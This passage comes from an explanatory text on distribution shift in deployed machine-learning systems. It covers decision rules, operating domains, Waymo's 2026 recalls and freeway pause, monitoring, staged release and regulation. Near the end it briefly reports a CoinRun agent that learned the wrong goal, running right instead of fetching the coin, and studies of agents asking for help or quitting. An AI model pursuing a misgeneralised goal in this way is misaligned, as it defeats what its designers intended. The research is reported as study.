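When some conflict remains, the developer needs a rule for choosing. Suppose there is also a compromise system, with errors of 8% under anticipated shifts and 24% under others:

| | Specialised | Compromise | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, anticipated shifts | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| Error, other shifts | 40% | 24% | 20% |
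| Expected error if p = 90% | 8.5% | 9.6% | 11% |
| Expected error if p = 80% | 12% | 11.2% | 12% |
| Worst case | 40% | 24% | 20% |
| Largest regret (points) | 20 | 4 | 5 |

Minimising **expected loss** favours the specialised system when p is above 84%, the compromise when p is between 67% and 84%, and the general system when p is below 67%. This rule uses all the available information and is the natural choice when the developer has a reasonable estimate of p. But a confident developer can justify almost any amount of specialisation by overestimating p.

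A developer can use the same rule to decide how to spend the next month, as well as to make the final choice. Suppose p is 90%. Early on, a month of work on anticipated shifts might cut the error under those shifts from 20% to 12%, which lowers the expected error by 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 points. Later, another month might cut it only from 5% to 4.5%, which lowers the expected error by 0.45 points. If a month of general work would cut the error under other shifts from 40% to 34%, it would lower the expected error by 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 points, so the developer should switch to general work. If errors under those other shifts are ten times as harmful, the general work is worth 6 points and the developer should switch much sooner.

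The worst-case rule selects the general system and doesn't require p. It suits decisions where one very bad outcome is unacceptable, but it doesn't account for how the system performs the rest of the time. It would still select the general system if that system's error under anticipated shifts were 19%. The result also depends on which futures the developer counts as possible, just as the result of distributionally robust optimization depends on the radius.

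**Regret** here is the gap between a system's error and that of the best available system under the same kind of shift. The regret rule picks the system whose largest regret is smallest. The specialised system has a regret of 0 points if the shift is anticipated and 20 otherwise, the compromise has 3 and 4, and the general system has 5 and 0, so the rule picks the compromise. This rule also works without p and is less pessimistic than the worst case, but adding an option that nobody would choose can change the result. If someone adds a system with errors of 30% and 15%, the compromise's largest regret rises to 9 points and the general system's stays at 5, so the rule now picks the general system.

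A developer can also set a limit on the error under anticipated shifts and choose the most robust system that meets it. A limit of 8% leads to the compromise, and a limit of 10% leads to the general system. This method is similar to robust satisficing, and it is easy to explain to a manager or regulator, who may already have an acceptable error rate in mind.

All of these rules require an estimate of the error under shifts that nobody foresaw. The developer is in a poor position to make one, because any test the developer writes is likely to reflect the shift model. One solution is to reserve part of the testing budget for people who have not seen that model, such as staff from another hospital or a separate team that knows what the system is for but not how its developers prepared it.

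Suppose they propose 20 changes, and the shift model includes 14 of them. That suggests a p of about 70%, with a 95% range from 46% to 88%. This is good evidence against releasing the specialised system if the threshold is 98%, but it does not settle the choice if the threshold is 80%. The system's average error on the other six changes can replace the assumed 40% or 20% as a first estimate. These figures are rough because the changes that people think of are not a random sample of the changes that will happen.

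Mintun and colleagues make a similar proposal for image research. They compare the alterations used in training to a training set and the corruptions used in testing to a test set, and point out that both are tiny, with about 10 alterations and 15 corruptions. They recommend separate validation and test sets of dissimilar corruptions. By this reasoning, the reserved budget should cover many different kinds of change, because 10,000 pictures with the same new distortion test only one kind.

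Once a developer fixes a failure that a reserved test revealed, the shift in that test becomes part of the shift model, so passing the test again is no longer evidence about unexpected shifts. Kang and colleagues advise against training on their unforeseen attacks for this reason, and Yin and colleagues expect robustness tests to need regular replacement. It is sensible to use some of the independent tests during development and keep the rest unused until the decision to release.

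## Limiting use and checking the shift model after release

A developer can prepare a system for more shifts, or restrict where people use it so that it encounters fewer of them. Restricting use is often quicker, but it makes the system less useful. After release, the developer can find out whether the shift model was right, provided someone wrote down the model's predictions and collects the data to check them.

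### Restricting the operating domain

An operating domain is the set of conditions in which a developer or regulator permits a system to run. California's rules for driverless cars describe it by area, type of road, speed, weather and time of day, among other limits. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, set out its approved domain in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which it sent to a state regulator. The domain included freeways, all speed limits, all hours and all rain and fog, but not driverless trips when snow or ice widely covers the road. As long as Waymo enforces that limit, a shift model that leaves out those roads is correct, however badly the cars would drive on them.

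Suppose a hospital program's shift model includes 70 of the next 100 shifts. In the previous section, the specialised system was the better choice only if the model included more than 80% of shifts. The developer now permits the program only on adult wards with the same laboratory machines and ordering rules as in its training data, and switches it off if any of these change. If this rules out 20 of the 30 shifts the model leaves out and 5 of the 70 it includes, the model includes 65 of the remaining 75, or 87%, so the specialised system becomes the better choice. However, doctors have to manage without it in the 25 cases ruled out.

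The developer did not have to foresee those 20 shifts, because a list of permitted conditions also excludes conditions that nobody thought of. Such a list works only for conditions that someone can check. For example, hospital staff can easily enforce a rule against new laboratory machines, but nobody could enforce one against doctors becoming more cautious.

Approval to drive in "all rain" proved too broad for Waymo's cars. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. The car detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but still drove on. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. A permanent fix was still in development weeks later.

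### Waymo's freeway pause

The company imposed a much larger restriction in November 2026 by pausing driverless freeway rides. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo had started offering these rides in California a year earlier, after years of autonomous freeway driving. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the problems that appeared in the spring, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) covers those that appeared in the autumn.

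| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo improved how it handled closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco | Freeway pause and a software update, with a return to freeways from 25 June |
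| 1 October to 6 November | Eight in closed lanes | – |
| 9 November | Three more | California's ban on 11 November, then a nationwide pause |

Three of the cars in the autumn incidents entered a construction closure on 5 November. The next day, another car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. California will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

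When freeways are outside Waymo's operating domain, its driverless cars should not encounter closed freeway lanes. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the pause stopped freeway service in five of the company's 15 metropolitan areas. Waymo continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets and to test cars on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

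The restriction is far wider than the problem, because almost all freeway driving takes place in open lanes. But Waymo could not exclude only closed lanes, because its cars sometimes failed to recognise them. It had already tried a narrower measure after the April incidents. Waymo can exclude all freeways because maps reliably identify them, but maps don't always include current lane closures.

Good average safety results did not prevent the ban. Sataua reports Waymo's finding that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that the software and vehicles keep changing, so data from earlier miles may come from a different system than the current one. An average over all driving can also hide a serious weakness in one rare condition.

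### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles from 2022, deals with dangers that arise although nothing in the vehicle is broken. For example, a working camera and working software may still be unable to interpret an unusual row of cones. The standard divides driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely:

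| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Ordinary rain | Closed freeway lanes, after the April incidents |
| **Unknown** | Strange situations that nobody listed but the car handles well | Situations that nobody listed and the car handles badly |

Developers aim to make the numbers of known and unknown unsafe scenarios acceptably small. They use varied testing and driving to find the unknown ones, and can then improve the system or exclude those scenarios from the operating domain.

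One of Waymo's November recalls probably began with an unknown unsafe scenario, one that few people would have listed in advance. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a car that followed a police officer's directions, had its view of the officer briefly blocked, and was then in a collision.

The failure at closed lanes was different because the shift model correctly predicted that cars would meet closures but was wrong about how the updated cars would behave there. A complete list of shifts would not have helped, since the company had known about closed lanes for months by October and had released a fix.

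### Scoring the shift model

A developer can learn from such errors only if it writes its predictions down before release. Each needs a date, a measurable result and either a probability or a range. Suppose a hospital developer makes four predictions for the coming year. The penalty for each is the squared difference between its probability and the result (1 if the change happens, 0 if not).

| Change within a year | Forecast | Happened? | Penalty | Penalty for predicting no change |
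|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider testing policy | 70% | Yes | 0.09 | 1 |
| New scanner | 40% | No | 0.16 | 0 |
| New definition of sepsis | 10% | No | 0.01 | 0 |
| New records software | 20% | Yes | 0.64 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.225 | 0.5 |

The developer easily beats the no-change forecast, but that forecast is a weak baseline here because it gives every change a probability of zero. If a quarter of such changes happened in past years, a forecast of 25% for each one would have an average penalty of 0.31. The developer still does better than that, though four predictions are too few to rule out luck.

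The developer needs to score predictions about a shift's effects separately from predictions about the shift itself. For example, the developer might write that if doctors order tests for 63% of patients, the program's error will rise from 20% to 45%. If testing reaches 63% and the error is 55%, the developer predicted the testing rate correctly but underestimated the error by 10 percentage points. A no-change forecast of 20% would have underestimated it by 35 points. OpenAI's comparison after release showed that a detailed simulation does not always beat a no-change forecast.

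By releasing its June software update, Waymo in effect predicted that its cars would enter fewer closed lanes. The table above lists 13 incidents in April and May and 11 in October and November, but these counts don't show whether the rate fell without the number of closures the cars met in each period. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. Claims Journal reports that US regulators are also investigating whether the update for this problem failed, since most of the violations they are examining came after Waymo released it. A developer who had predicted a rate for the updated software could have recognised a failed fix sooner.

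The developer should also record every shift that the model left out, including harmless ones. If staff record only harmful changes, the record will exaggerate how dangerous unanticipated shifts are and miss many of them. Hospital announcements, equipment orders and interviews with staff can reveal changes that never caused an error. Someone outside the team should decide whether the model included each change, because a vague entry in the model, such as "changes in testing", could cover almost anything. Over several years, this record gives a better estimate of the share of shifts that are anticipated, which is needed to choose between systems (see the previous section).

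### Monitoring inputs and outcomes

An input monitor compares recent inputs with those in the training data. In the hospital example, it would detect that the share of patients with a test order had risen from 26% to 63%. It doesn't require diagnoses, so it can raise an alarm within days.

But a conditional shift can leave the inputs unchanged. Suppose the hospital replaces doctors' judgement with a routine that orders a test for 50% of sick patients and 23% of healthy ones. The share of patients with an order is still 26%, so an input monitor detects nothing. Yet the chance of disease has fallen from 31% to 19% among patients with an order, and risen from 2.7% to 6.8% among those without one. For every 1,000 patients, the program now misses 50 who are sick instead of 20.

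Only outcomes can reveal this, and they often arrive late. If 1,000 patients come each month and a diagnosis takes six months to confirm, the program will have given estimates for about 6,000 people before the first outcomes under the new routine are available. Some outcomes never arrive in a usable form. If an alarm leads doctors to treat a patient early and the illness never develops, the record looks like a false alarm.

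The developer can learn some outcomes sooner by paying for examinations. For example, doctors could thoroughly examine 100 randomly chosen patients who have a test order, and the developer could investigate if 20 or fewer were sick. If an order still meant a 31% chance of disease, this rule would cause a false alarm only about 1% of the time. If the chance had fallen to 14%, as under the wider testing policy, the rule would detect the fall about 96% of the time. Reliably detecting a fall to 19% would require more patients.

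### How many cases are enough

Rare failures need far larger samples. If a failure occurs in a fraction r of cases, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n ≈ 3 / r.

A developer needs to observe about 100,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs in 0.003% of cases. If the monitor recognises only half of the failures, the developer needs about 200,000. If 100,000 cases contain no failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.003%.

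By this measure, some test requirements for driverless cars are modest. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets a minimum of 50,000 test miles for a light vehicle in each phase. Driving that far without a particular failure shows only that it probably happens less than once in 17,000 miles. If a car meets a lane closure every 1,000 miles, it will meet only about 50 during the test. Even if it handles all of them correctly, it could still mishandle up to 6% of closures. The state also requires other evidence of safety.

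The formula assumes that cases are independent, which they often are not. Seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes in one area on the same day in May. If they all met the same closure, they are closer to one observation than to seven. Driving past one closure 1,000 times likewise gives little information about how a car will handle a different one, so a developer should count distinct closures as well as miles.

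### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer starts with a few users or a narrow operating domain and widens it if the results are good. Suppose a chatbot will eventually write a million replies a day, and 0.003% of them will contain a serious failure. A full release would produce 30 failures a day, while a release to 1% of users would need to run for ten days to have a 95% chance of showing at least one.

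The small release needs at least as many replies to reveal the failure, but it limits the harm while people work out what is wrong. If that takes five days, the full release causes 150 further failures and the small release causes one or two. Releasing in stages therefore helps most when outcomes are slow to arrive.

Expanding use in stages keeps each change in conditions small. The California DMV requires companies to test self-driving cars with a safety driver, then without one, before they apply to run a commercial service. Waymo checks its cars in each new area before they drive there without a person at the wheel.

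A theorem supports this approach under strict assumptions. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an agent that can either act or fall back on a safe option that gives zero reward. The agent acts only in conditions close enough to familiar ones that a mistake cannot do too much harm, and it learns where acting gives a positive reward. Its average performance then approaches the best possible. The proof requires that rewards change gradually as conditions become less familiar and that the agent can measure how unfamiliar they are.

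Real systems can violate the first condition. A car that handles nearly every freeway mile well may fail completely the first time it encounters a row of traffic cones. A stage also tests the system only under the conditions that occur during it. Releasing a program to 1% of hospitals in July does not test it in the flu season, however many patients it is used on. The developer should therefore choose stages that add one new condition at a time, such as freeways or winter, and continue each stage until that condition has occurred often enough to test the system.

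### Asking for help

A system can also limit its own use by handing over to a person or taking a safe action when something seems wrong. Waymo designs its cars to reach a "minimal risk condition", for example by pulling over, when they encounter situations outside their permitted domain.

In one experiment, Plaut and his collaborators used CoinRun, the game in which an agent had learned to run right instead of fetching the coin. They let the agent pass control to an expert for the rest of a level, and measured how much reward it earned for a given number of requests. The two best methods were simple. In one, the agent asked for help when it had no strongly preferred action, and in the other, it asked at random moments.

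More elaborate detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than choosing levels at random and asking at the start. Plaut suggests that a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than those detectors usually have to find. Asking at random moments worked because an agent that had missed the coin kept playing, and so became more likely to ask. Asking at random moments would not help if the wrong goal caused immediate harm.

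Language models gave more encouraging results. The researchers tested 12 models on 144 tasks with simulated tools, and another model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Telling the models that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Detailed instructions on when to quit raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

This is good evidence that a simple instruction can make agents more careful, but weaker evidence that quitting is the reason. The researchers did not compare the instruction with one that only asked for safe behaviour. The tasks were also risky rather than deliberately unfamiliar, so the experiment does not show that the models can recognise a distribution shift.

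A system's confidence is an imperfect guide to when it needs help. In a test of 15 language models on multiple-choice questions, Plaut and his collaborators found that higher confidence went with more correct answers. But models trained for conversation were poorly calibrated, so 90% confidence did not mean a 90% chance of being right. A developer should therefore use measured errors to set the confidence threshold below which the system asks for help. Even that threshold may stop working after a shift. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that image classifiers and similar networks are often confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs.

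Detectors of unfamiliar inputs cannot catch some conditional shifts. In the hospital example, a test order is an ordinary input under every policy, so the program would never request help with it. Detection is also not enough if the system then responds wrongly, as when Waymo's car detected the flood but drove on. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue for monitoring whether the whole system is about to fail, rather than only whether one input looks unusual.

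People must also be available to handle the cases a program refers. If it refers 5% of 1,000 daily patients to a doctor, doctors must see 50 patients a day. A new scanner that makes 40% of the images look unfamiliar to the program would suddenly raise this to 400. The developer needs a plan for this, such as switching the program off and returning to the old procedure.

### What regulators ask for

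No major law explicitly requires developers to write a shift model, but developers write parts of one under several rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical AI submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one. Congress created the legal basis for these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI in December 2024.

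Under such a plan, the maker of the hospital program could commit to retraining it if the share of patients with test orders falls below 20% or rises above 35%. The plan could also require testing the new version on at least 1,000 recent patients and set a maximum error. This lets the maker respond quickly to a shift it anticipated. However, the plan is voluntary, and it covers changes to the product, not everything that might change in the hospital. An unanticipated shift may need a modification outside the plan, which can require a new application.

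The European Union's AI Act sets broader duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit and medicine. These systems must be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their lifecycle, and as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their environment. Their training data must take account of the places and groups in which they will be used. If a system keeps learning, its developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. Providers must also monitor performance after release.

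The Act does not specify which shifts to test or how much accuracy a system may lose, so two developers could interpret these duties very differently. Most of the duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Developers need to confirm which date applies to their system.

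California's rules for driverless cars, adopted in April 2026, are more specific. Companies must prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The state can limit how many cars a company runs and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.

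A safety case depends on conditions staying roughly as the developer described them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes limiting approval to a set period and reassessing before any extension. Auditors would keep checking the safety case during that period and withdraw approval if new evidence contradicted it. A written shift model would make their work much easier, because it could list in advance the results that would contradict each prediction.
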